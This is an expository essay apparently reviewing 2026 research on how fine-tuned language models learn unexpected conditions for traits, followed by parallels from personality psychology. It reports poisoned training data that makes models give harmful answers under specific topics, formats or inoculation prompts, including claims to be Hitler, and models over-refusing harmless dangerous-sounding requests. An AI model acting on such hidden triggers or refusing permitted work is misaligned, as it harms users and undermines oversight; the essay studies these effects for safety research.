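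In a second experiment, Dubiński and colleagues generated recipes in which every fish or seafood dish contained something poisonous and every other dish was safe. With 20% poisonous recipes in the training data, GPT-4o gave no harmful answers to the ordinary questions. It gave harmful answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% of the time when the user wanted to make a quick buck in the maritime industry. Neither question asked for a recipe, and the researchers excluded any answers that contained one.

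The condition had therefore spread from fish dishes to boats and the sea, which people would also group together by topic. The boundary was less clear in GPT-4.1, which gave some harmful answers to ordinary questions even with 10% poisonous recipes.

Mai and Kaczér (2026), in *ContextLift*, found a similar spread with professional advice. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on bad security, legal or medical advice, along with a smaller number of good answers to unrelated requests. The resulting models gave harmful answers to between 1.9% and 5.6% of general questions. When a sentence about the user's situation in the relevant field came before the question, the rates rose to 18.9% for security, 41.9% for law and 58.2% for medicine. Sentences about everyday matters had much less effect, although the medical model still gave harmful answers 11.7% of the time.

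In all these experiments, the models tied the behaviour to a feature that distinguished the bad examples from the good ones. The resulting condition looks fairly natural to people when that feature was a topic and gerrymandered when it was a format, though the models may have learned both in the same way.

### Patterns that nobody planned

Developers usually assemble the data for an assistant's later training from many datasets, each meant to teach one skill. If the prompts in one dataset share a style, a model can learn to use that skill whenever a prompt has that style. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for such accidental associations in Tülu 3, whose developer, Ai2, has released the training data.

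One accident involved formal vocabulary. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the data, and 85% of those uses are in a single coding dataset. Tülu 3 sometimes responded to formally worded questions about language by writing code.

Another involved LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics. In one mathematics dataset, 23% of prompts contained LaTeX, compared with only 0.07% in the other datasets, and 65% of answers used sympy, a Python library for algebra. Tülu 3 cannot run Python, so when it imitates these answers it may invent the library's output. When Murray and colleagues added LaTeX to problems from a different collection without changing their meaning, the model's use of sympy rose by 50%, and its accuracy fell because the invented results were often wrong.

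The researchers also restyled 1,500 logical reasoning questions from BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models. They added labels such as "Context:", which Tülu 3 had seen in exercises on extracting facts from a passage. Tülu 3 then used 70% fewer tokens on average, often answering in a single word, and its accuracy dropped by 14%. Answers from Qwen2-7B, a comparison model with different training, changed little in length or accuracy, so the new style hadn't simply made the questions harder.

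These cues are easy to put into English. "The question contains LaTeX" takes four words, so by description length the cue is natural for people as well. It seems arbitrary because people see no reason for it to affect how someone solves a problem. In cases like this, people and models can both pick out the cue, but they have learned to expect different things from it.

When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. Murray and colleagues then tried about 60 wordings of a similar question, 20 times each. Haiku always rejected "Is it correct that 2+5=7?" but never rejected "Is it true that 2+5=7?" It rejected the sum every time when "2" was written as "2.0", but only 5% of the time when "5" was written as "5.0". Putting brackets around "2+5" removed the problem. The researchers found no clear pattern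 in syntax or formatting.

No one has found a short English description of this condition. It might have a short description in terms of Haiku's features, or it might be arbitrary and complicated in those terms too. The experiment used only the model's answers, so it can't distinguish these possibilities.

### Answer length and an apparent cure

An irrelevant detail can also mislead researchers about whether a trait is gone. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B on harmful financial advice, then on safe advice, then on harmful advice again. The first round made the model broadly misaligned. About 40 safe examples sharply reduced the rate of misaligned responses. The model then stayed aligned during the second round of harmful advice, so the brief correction seemed to have made it resistant.

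But the safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, the model became misaligned again in the final round, so the apparent resistance had depended largely on length. People comparing the two sets of answers would describe one as good advice and the other as bad, and might not mention that one was longer. The researchers didn't establish how length produced the effect. The model may have learned a style of answering from the safe examples, along with or instead of a tendency to avoid harm.

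This evidence comes from one model and mainly one dataset, though the researchers report similar trends with medical advice. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment in three models was low after most combinations of harmful training followed by corrective training, so it would be wrong to dismiss every successful correction as an effect of length. But that result concerns behaviour straight after the correction, while Rao and colleagues saw the clearest effect of length when they tried to undo the correction.

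### False premises and dangerous words

People can also state a condition briefly while a model learns a different one. Tülu 3's training data included about 11,000 prompts meant to teach it to disagree with users when appropriate. In about 250 of them, the user asked when someone had invented something they hadn't, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. The intended condition was that the premise is false. Tülu 3 learned something closer to "when someone asks about an invention in this form", so it also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod.

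Retraining suggests that the models could tell many true inventions from false ones, although the original examples could be answered correctly without doing so. Murray and colleagues varied the number of false inventions in the data and added true ones with correct answers. Adding true inventions made the models less likely to deny true facts, and they still rejected over 90% of the false inventions.

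The learned condition also depended on where the question came in the conversation, which people would be unlikely to guess. Tülu 3 denied true inventions most often when the question came first, and earlier exchanges on any subject made the denials less frequent. The rate was lower even after ten examples of the assistant denying an invention, which a person would expect to encourage more denials. The researchers suggest that the model had learned a format in which no context precedes the question.

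Behaviour alone can't show that a model fails to represent a condition. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that, on average, later training made models' answers less sensitive to what the models represented. The effect was uneven, and three of the six clear decreases did not hold when the researchers changed the wording or order of the prompt.

Refusals show a similar mismatch. Most people can tell that "How do I blow up a house?" is a dangerous request and "How do I blow up a balloon?" is not. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, fine-tuned several models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 dangerous requests. In one version, the answer to each dangerous request was a stock refusal followed by a reason, and in another it was only the reason.

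After training with both parts, Llama-3.1-8B helped with only 39% and 41% of the harmless but dangerous-sounding requests in two test sets. After training with reasons alone, it helped with 71% and 60%, and after training with reasons that named the requested action, it helped with 80% and 72%. In all three cases, it complied with at most 6% of the truly harmful requests. The model's condition for refusing had partly shifted from harmful requests to requests with dangerous-sounding words, and changing the answers moved it back towards the condition humans use.

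A model can also learn too broad a condition. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes models that were trained on behaviour appropriate in its original context and then showed it in contexts where it was inappropriate. On tests of gender equality, rates of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% before training to 29.2–51.1% afterwards. On privacy, they rose from at most 2.4% to 11.9–31.2%. None of the training examples was harmful in its own context, so a person checking them one at a time would have found nothing wrong.

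### Instructions and their opposites

Developers sometimes try to control a trait's condition with an inoculation prompt, an instruction during training that makes unwanted behaviour look requested. They hope the model will show the behaviour only under that instruction. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by training GPT-4.1 on 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions whose answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography. All 90 questions asked for an unusual answer format. Without inoculation, the trained models gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time when asked for it in that format.

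The first inoculation prompt was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The researchers used it to train ten models that differed only in their random seeds, and excluded one in which it failed. With no system prompt, four of the ten never claimed to be Hitler and three did so at most 1% of the time. With the inoculation prompt restored, the rate was close to 100%. It was also substantial with the prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters".

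To a person, the second instruction forbids what the first one asks for. A condition that covers both is hard to describe in terms of what the user wants, but it could be simple for a model that responds to shared words or to any mention of adopting a character. In the earlier toy model, which adds up weighted features, a small weight on "never" would barely offset the several features the two prompts share.

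Under the instruction "When roleplaying, be funny!", some runs produced models that never claimed to be Hitler, while others produced models that did so up to 90% of the time. All runs started from the same model and used the same training data, so the simplicity of a condition for that model can't by itself explain which boundary each run learned. Several boundaries may have fitted the data about equally well.

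Inoculation may not have created the "be funny" trigger. In models trained without inoculation, the same prompt raised the rate from 31% to 69%, while the inoculation prompt lowered it to zero. The other system prompts raised or lowered the rate with no clear pattern. Some of the reactions in inoculated models may therefore have little to do with the wording of the inoculation prompt.

A second inoculation prompt, which told the model to answer personal questions as a well-known person from the 20th century might have, gave much tidier results. Models trained with it never claimed to be Hitler without a system prompt, but did so in 90% of answers when given the inoculation prompt. Some paraphrases with quite different wording also elicited the claim, which suggests that the models responded to meaning. But removing either "well-known" or "20th-century" from the prompt brought the rate to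 zero. Dubiński and colleagues caution that the two prompts illustrate a range of outcomes and don't establish a general pattern.

In an experiment on teaching materials, a message that contradicted the training prompts also led to harmful answers. The training prompts asked for insecure code for legitimate purposes such as a course, and GPT-4.1 afterwards gave almost no harmful answers to ordinary questions. The researchers then surrounded the questions with a similar message about preparing a class, but this one said the answer would not intentionally contain errors. The rate of harmful answers rose to 7.1%. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same message, so the message alone was not responsible. The rate for GPT-4o was only 0.3%.

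In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, by contrast, the cue generalised by meaning. Misaligned behaviour was triggered by English synonyms for an invented token, which the models themselves had suggested. On questions similar to the training data, the rate of misaligned answers was 21% by default, 38% with "sandbox", 43% with "simulation" and 51% with "quarantine". All four rates were zero before the models were trained on risky advice. So a learned boundary may be unaffected by a word that reverses the meaning of a sentence and still extend to synonyms absent from the training prompts.

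### Letters inside tokens

Some conditions may be hard for a model because of how it receives text. Someone reading a question sees its letters, so the condition "the question contains the letter e" is short and easy to check. A language model receives the question as a sequence of numbered tokens, and a token's number doesn't indicate its spelling.

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and has no information about their spelling. To state the condition in terms of those tokens, someone would have to mark each one as containing an "e" or not. This takes up to 50,000 bits, while the English version takes one short sentence. In practice the description is probably far shorter, because models can learn spelling from dictionaries, rhymes and typing errors. A model can also write a word out one letter at a time, which makes each letter a separate token, but this is an extra step,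 like counting spaces.

Not every rule about letters is difficult for a model. In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues discarded all training answers that contained a word beginning with "a". They wanted to alter the mix of answers, not test what models know about spelling. But a model could follow much of that rule without knowing any spelling, by avoiding a few common words such as "a", "and" and "are", which are usually single tokens. This shortcut wouldn't work for a rule about the fourth letter of every word.

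### Simple for the model or frequent in its data?

When a model follows a cue, the cue may be simple for it, or may just have appeared often with the behaviour in training. The earlier account of learning as compression helps to separate these. Suppose that learning to use a cue takes L bits, that the cue applies to n training examples, and that using it saves s bits on each. It is then worth learning when

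n · s > L

A model may follow a cue because the cue is simple (small L) or because it is frequent (large n), so when a model follows a cue after 100,000 examples, we learn little about whether the cue is simple.

Tülu 3, for example, tends to end its answers to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct". Murray and colleagues found this pattern in more than 100,000 training examples, with the phrase following 93% of prompts that had numbered parts. The habit disappeared when they removed the phrase from the data, and it became stronger or weaker as they raised or lowered the share of examples that contained it. This is good evidence that the data caused the habit, but with so many examples, even a fairly complicated cue would have been worth learning.

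Other cues took far fewer examples. Only 220 of about 940,000 examples taught Tülu 3 who had made it, yet it sometimes said that Ai2 had also made other companies' models. The habit of denying true inventions involved about 250 examples. Such small numbers suggest that the model could already recognise these forms of question easily. The rest of the dataset that taught disagreement also contributed to the denials, since the model denied fewer true inventions overall when the researchers removed it.

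Mai and Kaczér tested frequency more directly. In their original mix, bad answers came with professional topics and good answers never did. They replaced half of the good examples with second copies of the other half, and sometimes added a sentence to each copy. The table shows the percentage of answers that were harmful when a general question followed a sentence about the relevant profession.

| What the copies contained | Security | Law | Medicine |
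|---|---|---|---|
| No copies, only the original good examples | 18.9 | 41.9 | 58.2 |
| The same examples again | 22.1 | 39.8 | 59.1 |
| An added sentence from everyday chat | 6.0 | 15.3 | 22.3 |
| An added sentence from the fine-tuning data | 2.6 | 6.1 | 12.8 |

Repeating the good examples made almost no difference, but adding one everyday sentence to them had a large effect. The added sentences contained no professional advice, so these copies may have taught the model to respond to the request itself and pay less attention to the situation described before it. The model still gave bad advice on at least 92.9% of requests in the field it had trained on. The condition for its bad advice had moved closer to "when someone asks for this kind of advice", which is also how a person would describe the training data.

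Mai and Kaczér call the situation a simpler feature than the request. In their original mix, both features separated the bad examples from the good ones perfectly, so reliability can't explain why the model also responded to the situation. Simplicity is a plausible explanation, but they didn't measure how easily the model could extract either feature before training. They also studied only one small model, and about 40% of its answers to questions with professional cues were incoherent when the training mix contained no good examples.

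More ordinary data can help in other cases. When Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary chats, 0.41% of its answers were harmful under the Python instruction. That was about ten times the rate without the instruction, but far below the 22.3% they found after training on a mix with 20% insecure code. Ordinary chats rarely look like the Python prompt, so the order of training may matter as well as which cues occur with good answers.

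Kim and Kim's experiment used the same dangerous requests in each version, so the frequency of the cues stayed constant. Only the answers differed, but the models still learned different conditions for refusing. A stock refusal can be the same whether the request is about blowing up a house or a balloon, so words like "blow up" predict it quite well. A reason that mentions destroying a house depends on more of the request. In the inequality, changing the answer changes s, the number of bits that a cue saves.

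Dubiński and colleagues also varied the answers while keeping the cue constant. They collected wrong answers to 6,000 trivia questions and put the same inoculation prompt before each one. In on-policy training, a model learns from its own answers, while in off-policy training it learns from another model's. When later asked the general questions under the exact inoculation prompt, GPT-4.1 gave harmful answers 11.6% of the time after on-policy training and 21.6% of the time after off-policy training. After on-policy training, it gave no harmful answers under a prompt with the opposite meaning.

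The inoculation prompt appeared in every example in both cases, so its frequency can't explain the difference. A better explanation is that the prompt already told the model to give wrong answers, and the model's own wrong answers were close to what it would have written anyway. This left little to learn, so s was small. Another model's answers are more surprising, and a model trained on them can reduce the surprise by changing how it behaves whenever the prompt appears.

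The researchers tested this by sorting answers from five models into five sets, from most to least probable under the model being trained. With the most probable set, DeepSeek-V3.1 gave harmful answers under the inoculation prompt 0.2% of the time. The rate rose to 8.7% with the fourth set and was 7.4% with the least probable. In Qwen3-32B, it rose from 2.7% with the first set to 15.8% with the fourth.

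The benefit of on-policy training varied between models. In another version of the trivia experiment, it reduced DeepSeek-V3.1's rate from 18.4% to 2.1%, but Qwen3-32B's only from 16.1% to 15.1%. Training on another model's reasoning as well as its answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. These experiments are evidence that frequency isn't the whole explanation, but they don't show that the cue's simplicity explains the rest, because the cue stayed the same.

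To test simplicity itself, researchers would need to measure how extractable two cues are in the original model, then compare them when they occur equally often and predict the behaviour equally well. Lovering and colleagues came close to this with grammar, and Cruz and colleagues with film reviews. For broad traits such as honesty, the studies above show that models learn unexpected conditions and that the data largely determine which ones. They give weaker evidence that those conditions were the simplest available to the model.

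Frequency and simplicity are also hard to separate because frequency in pretraining can make a pattern simple for the model by the time fine-tuning begins.

### Searching for conditions in words

The known examples are also a biased sample, because researchers mostly find conditions that they can describe. Murray and colleagues built a search tool called SURF, which starts from a description of a failure, such as refusing a harmless request. It has a list of attributes in English, such as "The query is in Russian", which a language model extracted from training prompts. SURF picks up to five attributes, has a model write a prompt that fits them, and has another model score the response from 0 to 100 for how badly it fails. It then gives each attribute a a weight:

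w(a) = Σ s_j, summed over the highest-scoring prompts j that used attribute a

Here s_j is the score of prompt j. Attributes with higher weights are more likely to appear in the next round, so the search gradually concentrates on combinations that produce failures.

The tool works well for many failures. When the researchers searched for unnecessary refusals, all 75 final prompts for Claude Haiku 4.5 produced one, but only about 1% did for the larger Claude Opus 4.5. Small changes of wording usually reduced the failure rates only slightly. This is expected, because the search favours conditions that can be described in English, and a reworded prompt usually still fits the description.

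If no short combination of attributes describes a condition, SURF can find it only by luck. A typical search uses at most about 108,000 prompts (15 parallel runs of up to 20 rounds, with about 360 prompts per round). If one in a million such prompts triggered a failure, the search would have about a 10% chance of finding one. Finding one would raise the weights of whichever attributes that prompt had, but most new prompts with the same attributes would miss the condition.

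A related tool, TURF, traces failures back to the training data and has a similar limit. It describes each training prompt with ten English attributes and looks for those that often occur with the unwanted behaviour. It will return the best match from its list even if none of the attributes captures what the model responds to. In Haiku's case, an attribute such as "asks whether a simple sum is correct" would apply to both "Is it correct that 2+5=7?", which the model always rejected, and "Is it true that 2+5=7?", which it never rejected.

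## Which categories predict behaviour in new situations

Testers describe a model's traits mainly to predict how it will respond to untried prompts. Either human categories or the model's own features may predict this better, and the better predictor need not be the one that sounds more natural. Personality psychologists have long faced a similar choice, because they must decide which situations to treat as alike before they can say whether someone behaves consistently.

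### Consistent by whose grouping?

For much of the twentieth century, psychologists looked for traits by checking whether people kept their rank order across situations. If Anna is more conscientious than Ben in the classroom, for example, she should also be more conscientious in the library. But behaviour in one situation typically correlated at 0.3 or less with the same kind of behaviour in another. In 1968, Walter Mischel concluded that the concept of traits as broad dispositions was "untenable" (quoted in Krahé, 1990, *Situation cognition and coherence in personality*).

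One response was to average each person's behaviour over many situations. If the correlation between single situations is r, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the correlation between averages over two different sets of k situations:

r_k = k · r / (1 + (k − 1) · r)

With r = 0.2 and k = 20, r_k is about 0.83, so averages can be very stable even when behaviour in one situation poorly predicts behaviour in the next. *A Cognitive-Affective System Theory of Personality* (Mischel and Shoda, 1995) compares such averages to climate. Knowing that San Francisco is generally cooler than Los Angeles is useful, but it is not enough to predict tomorrow's weather. Similarly, a model's average rate of honesty is not enough to predict whether it will be honest in a particular situation.

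In 1974, Daryl Bem and Andrea Allen argued that researchers were partly responsible for findings that people behave inconsistently. Before measuring a trait, a researcher decides which situations and behaviours belong to it, and a subject who groups them differently may seem inconsistent while behaving quite regularly. Suppose a researcher counts both returning library books on time and keeping a tidy desk as conscientious. A student who cares about obligations to other people, and doesn't think of tidiness as one, will return the books and leave the desk in a mess. The assistant that lies in Python would look inconsistent for the same reason to anyone who groups all questions together.

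Bem and Allen therefore expected a trait to predict the behaviour of some people and not others, and they tried to identify the predictable people in advance. They generally looked for people who saw themselves as consistent. For conscientiousness, they measured the relative variation in a person's answers across questionnaire items. Biesanz, West and Graziano report that people with low variation described themselves more similarly to how others described them, as Bem and Allen had predicted. But several later authors objected that using relative variation introduced extra error.

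Agreement between descriptions is also weaker evidence than consistent behaviour. Mischel and Philip Peake tested behaviour more thoroughly at Carleton College, where they repeatedly observed 63 students in places such as the classroom, the dormitory and the library. Undergraduates at the college had chosen which behaviours and settings were relevant to conscientiousness. Students who considered themselves consistent were not significantly more consistent across situations than those who considered themselves variable. According to Mischel and Shoda, Bem and Allen's own data showed the same pattern.

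The method of identifying consistent people may have been part of the problem. *The reliability and validity of Bem and Allen's measure of cross-situational consistency* describes a study in which people answered questions like Bem and Allen's twice, and their two sets of answers agreed poorly. The questions still had some validity, since people who said their academic behaviour varied tended to have more variable grades.

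The studies also tested Bem and Allen's charge only indirectly. Bem and Allen, like Mischel and Peake, sorted the people but used one grouping of situations for everybody. Neither pair found out how each subject grouped the situations, which is the obvious remedy if subjects group them in their own ways. Bem recalls in *Assessing situations assessing persons* that he then looked for a way to describe both persons and situations in "a directly commensurate language".

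In three small studies of anxiety, Krahé looked for coherent behaviour, meaning behaviour that follows a regular pattern for each person even though it varies between situations and may change the person's rank relative to others. Krahé collected situations that made people anxious and compared how similar each person thought the situations were with how similarly that person behaved in them. One study had 28 participants and 12 situations, or 66 pairs of situations per person. All three studies supported the idea that people behave more similarly in situations they regard as similar. However, at least one relied on people's reports of their own behaviour, and someone who thinks two situations are alike might report similar behaviour for that reason alone.

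### If-then profiles at a summer camp

Yuichi Shoda, Mischel and Jack Wright had much better records of behaviour. They observed children aged 7 to 13 for an average of 167 hours each at a six-week residential summer camp. Earlier researchers had usually worked with nominal situations, which are places and activities such as the dining hall, woodworking or an arithmetic test. Knowing that a boy is aggressive during woodworking does little to help predict his behaviour at a camp without a workshop. But if researchers know that he is aggressive there because other children tease him, they can predict what he will do wherever someone teases him. Shoda and his colleagues therefore wanted to define situations by psychological features that recur in many places.

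To find these features, they asked children and staff to tell them everything about a particular child, "so I will know him as well as you do". The speakers often added conditions, such as "when someone teases him about his glasses". The researchers grouped these conditions statistically and found two main features: whether the interaction was positive or negative, and whether the other person was a child or an adult counsellor. They settled on five situations: being teased or threatened by another child, warned by an adult, given a time-out by an adult, approached in a friendly way by another child, and praised by an adult.

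The researchers then compared each child with the others in the same situation:

z_cs = (f_cs − mean_s) / SD_s

Here f_cs is how often child c showed a behaviour in situation s, and mean_s and SD_s are the average and standard deviation for all the children in that situation. Standardizing the scores this way removes the effect a situation has on everyone. The pattern that remains is the child's if-then profile. One child was far more verbally aggressive than others after a warning from an adult, but less aggressive than average when another child was friendly. A second child was most aggressive when another child was friendly and not especially aggressive after a warning.

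Children's profiles on one set of occasions correlated with their profiles on another, whereas pure noise would have given correlations near zero. The average correlation was 0.47 for verbal aggression, 0.41 for compliance, 0.28 for whining and 0.19 for prosocial talk, all statistically significant. With only the three negative situations (teasing, warnings and time-outs), it was still 0.48 for verbal aggression and 0.45 for compliance, but the correlations for whining and prosocial talk were no longer significant. So the children's aggression and compliance differed in stable ways between these three situations, which a simple division into pleasant and unpleasant would have missed.

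The same idea may explain the result at Carleton. When Mischel and Shoda reanalysed those data, the students who considered themselves consistent had if-then profiles with an average stability near 0.5, while the other students' profiles had negligible stability. The first group may have been right about themselves, if they meant that they behaved the same way in the same kind of situation.

The camp correlations are moderate, and they don't show whether dividing up the summer another way would have predicted behaviour less well. Mischel and Shoda argue that it would have if the division mattered to the researcher but not to the children. For a language model, nominal situations are labels such as "coding help" or "medical advice". By the same argument, a tester should look for features that matter to the model and recur under many labels. The camp researchers could find such features by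 listening to the children and staff. A tester can't interview a community of models to learn how one of them sorts its prompts, so many researchers have given the model a questionnaire.

### Asking a model about itself

A personality questionnaire assumes that certain items belong together. "I worry about things" and "I keep my cool" both concern neuroticism, for instance, so someone who agrees with the first should disagree with the second. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, tested this assumption on 56 models. They represented each answer as

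x_ij = m + k_j · (θ_i − m) + b_i + ε_ij

where x_ij is model i's answer to item j, m is the midpoint of the scale, θ_i is the model's level of the trait and ε_ij is noise. The sign k_j is +1 for items like the one about worrying and −1 for reversed items like the one about keeping cool. The term b_i is the response bias, a tendency to answer towards one end of the scale whatever the item is about.

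Suppose a model answers 4 on a five-point scale to every item of both kinds. Let R_f be its average answer to the ordinary items and R_r its average answer to the reversed ones. The estimates are then

θ = m + (R_f − R_r) / 2 = 3 + 0 = 3
b = (R_f + R_r) / 2 − m = 4 − 3 = 1

The model is in the middle of the scale for neuroticism but tends to agree with questionnaire items, so a questionnaire with only items about worrying would have made it look neurotic.

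This was close to the typical case. Among 20,993 people, those who agreed more with the ordinary items agreed less with the reversed ones, with correlations between −0.69 and −0.82 for the five traits in the questionnaire. Among the models, the correlations were positive, between 0.61 and 0.81. Response bias accounted for 81–90% of the variation between models, compared with 9–16% between people. Larger open models were only slightly less biased than smaller ones. The ten proprietary models were less biased than the open ones, but still more biased than people on several traits.

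For these models, a feature of the answer format predicted responses to new items better than the human grouping of items by topic. People can easily understand that feature, though, and the researchers found it without looking inside any model. The percentages measure differences between models, so if developers had trained all 56 to be equally calm, calmness would account for none of the variation, even though every model had it. Such uniform training is probably not the main explanation, since the models' estimated traits were mostly near the middle of the scale.

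Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, found that changing only the order of the questions could also shift models' scores considerably. They asked the same questions in 250 random orders, within a continuing conversation. Larger models gave steadier answers, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 on a five-point scale. The researchers also adapted the items to language models, for example by replacing "Is depressed, blue" with "Focuses on negative aspects". This didn't significantly change the variability of the answers, so the instability can't be due only to asking models about human experiences.

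A model could also describe itself consistently but not behave as described. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik et al., 2025) compared 12 models' questionnaire scores with their performance on tasks that measured risk-taking, social bias, honesty and sycophancy. Only about 24% of the associations between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of these, 52% were in the direction that research on people would suggest, compared with 50% by chance alone. Some larger models did better, but the only one clearly above chance was the largest Qwen model, with 82% of associations in the expected direction. Prompting the models to be agreeable made them describe themselves as much more agreeable but had no detectable effect on their sycophancy.

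Han and colleagues based their expectations on research on people, so a model with perfectly regular dispositions would fail the test if its traits were connected to tasks differently than people's are. Even so, the results are a good reason not to infer a model's behaviour from its self-description. Researchers can look at its activations instead.

### Changing a trait across many situations

Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, looked for internal features that correspond to human personality traits in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small open model. They had a language model write pairs of opposite reactions to a collection of everyday situations, 500 pairs for each of five traits. They then searched a sparse autoencoder's dictionary for entries active mostly on one side of the pairs. Finally, they added or subtracted the chosen entry's direction while the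 DeepSeek model gave advice about a separate set of situations.

Without any intervention, the model chose the more extraverted option 45% of the time. Adding the extraversion direction raised this to 66%, and subtracting it lowered it to 40%. The corresponding figures for neuroticism were 21%, 44% and 10%. Openness barely shifted, rising from 52% to 54% or falling to just under 52%. At least 94% of the answers remained coherent and usable throughout. This check mattered because a rival method raised the neuroticism score to 93% but left only 14% of the answers usable.

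These results suggest that one direction can influence a model's behaviour across many situations that people would connect with the same trait, but they don't establish that the model itself connects those situations. The researchers took both the traits and the situations from human taxonomies, and the two reactions in each pair were responses to the same situation, so the search picked out differences between kinds of behaviour, not kinds of situation. Geng and colleagues' comparison of human and model trait structure has the same limitation.

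The scores are also averages over situations. A rise of 21 percentage points could come from a modest change in every situation, or from a very large change in a third of them and none in the rest. To predict the model's answer in a particular situation, a tester needs to know which happened.

### Predicting harmful answers from earlier activations

Emergent misalignment occurs when a model trained on narrow examples, such as insecure code, gives harmful answers to unrelated questions. Some questions bring out far more harm than others. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried to predict which individual questions would do so, using activations recorded before the narrow training.

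They used two Qwen models with 32 billion parameters. They ran each test question through the model without letting it answer, which gave a list of activations a_i for question i. They then took 150 random directions d_j and calculated

v_ij = (a_i · d_j)²

so that 150 numbers described each question. After the narrow training, they sampled 50 or 100 answers to each question, and a judge model scored the answers from 0 for harmful to 100 for harmless. Using some of the questions, they fitted a regression that predicted a question's score from its 150 numbers, and then tested it on the remaining questions.

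The researchers measured success by R², the share of the variation in scores that the predictions explained. For predictions made from the original assistants' activations, R² on new questions ranged from 0.22 to 0.52. On 1,414 everyday questions, with a model trained on risky financial advice, the better of two versions reached an R² of 0.44 and reduced the typical error from 26.5 points to 19.7. R² fell to about zero when the researchers shuffled the scores among the questions.

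This is the best support so far for using a model's own categories to predict its behaviour. Random directions don't depend on a human view of which questions are alike, and the narrow training can't have created differences that existed before it. But the researchers fitted the regression to scores they collected after the training, so a tester who copied the method would have to fine-tune the model and score its answers to some questions before predicting its answers to the rest.

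A more serious limitation is that Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues didn't compare predictions from activations with predictions from human labels. Activations reflect a question's topic and wording, which people could also label, so a regression on a dozen simple labels, such as whether a question asks for advice or mentions money, might have predicted the scores just as well. The researchers also used only one family of models, and trained them with a method that adjusts a small set of added weights.

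The researchers also measured how much of each test question's activation lay in the subspace that best described the training questions. During fine-tuning, the activations of questions with more overlap tended to change in ways more like those of the training questions. With activations from the last token at a middle layer, the overlap accounted for about 84% of the variation in this similarity, compared with 3% for random directions. At the final layer, it accounted for only 26%. This fits shard theory's expectation that training on some inputs will also affect inputs that are similar for the model, but the result concerns changes in activations, which do not necessarily make the answers more harmful.

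The scores for individual questions also show how a human category can mislead. After training on insecure code, a Qwen coding model answered eight questions both in plain form and with a template to fill in. Its average harmlessness score was almost the same in both cases, at 90.5 for the plain questions and 90.6 for the templates. But with the template, the score for a bored user rose from 83.0 to 99.9, and the score for a user who was tired of her husband fell from 93.7 to 81.7. "When the answer must fit a template" would therefore be a poor condition for this model, although it worked well for the models that Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned. A condition that combined the template with the topic might predict better, but it would take longer to state.

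### When an exception is worth stating

A tester can weigh the value of a condition against its length by counting bits. In an invented example, an assistant is honest on 90% of ordinary prompts but on only 20% of prompts in format F, which make up 10% of all prompts. The uncertainty about a yes-or-no outcome with probability p is

H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p)

A tester who ignores the format knows only the overall rate of honesty, which is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.83. The uncertainty is then H(0.83), or about 0.66 bits per prompt. For a tester who takes the format into account, it is

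0.9 × H(0.9) + 0.1 × H(0.2) = 0.9 × 0.469 + 0.1 × 0.722 ≈ 0.49

Knowing about F therefore saves about 0.163 bits per prompt, or 163 bits over 1,000 prompts. The exception earns its place in the description if stating it costs less than that. (The tester must also state a second rate of honesty, which adds a few bits.)

The number of bits in a description depends on the vocabulary. Suppose F means that the answer must be a Python string. The table uses the same rough estimates as before, about 15.6 bits for an English word and 20 bits for one feature out of a million.

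| How the tester states F | Cost in bits | Net saving over 1,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| One of the model's features | 20 | 143 |
| "When the answer must be a Python string" | 125 | 38 |
| A list of which 100 prompts are in F | 464 | −301 |

The exception is worth stating in either English or the model's features, but stating it becomes worthwhile after about 120 prompts in the model's features and about 765 in English. English would probably need fewer prompts for a condition such as an even number of spaces, which is easy to state in English but hard for a model to extract.

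Testing more prompts would not make the list worthwhile, because each further prompt adds about H(0.1) = 0.47 bits to the list and saves only 0.163 bits. In general, the saving per prompt is the mutual information between the behaviour and the condition, which can never exceed the uncertainty about whether a prompt meets the condition. So if a vocabulary can express a condition only by listing its cases, including the condition never shortens the description, however strongly it affects behaviour. The list also doesn't help with a new prompt. Such a condition is gerrymandered relative to the vocabulary in a fairly precise sense.

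The table assumes that each description picks out exactly the right prompts. Suppose instead that the English phrase covers only half of the prompts in F, because the assistant also lies in response to some other requests for code. The other half then count as ordinary prompts, which lowers the honesty rate on ordinary prompts from 90% to about 86%. The phrase now saves only about 74 bits over 1,000 prompts, so it takes more bits to state than it saves. The model's feature could fit badly too, and in practice it takes few bits to state only for someone who can read the activations. A customer who sees only the model's answers has to use a description in words.

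### A direct comparison

The same accounting suggests an experiment. A researcher would fine-tune a model on a mix in which the bad examples share a format, a topic and some wording, then collect its answers to several thousand varied prompts. People who hadn't seen the answers would sort the prompts into kinds and describe each kind in English. Separately, the researcher would group the same prompts by the model's activations from before the fine-tuning, without using the human labels. For each set of conditions C, the researcher would estimate the rate of the behaviour for each kind on half of the prompts and use those rates to predict the other half. The score would be

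S(C) = L(C) − Σ log₂ p_C(y_i), summed over the held-out prompts i

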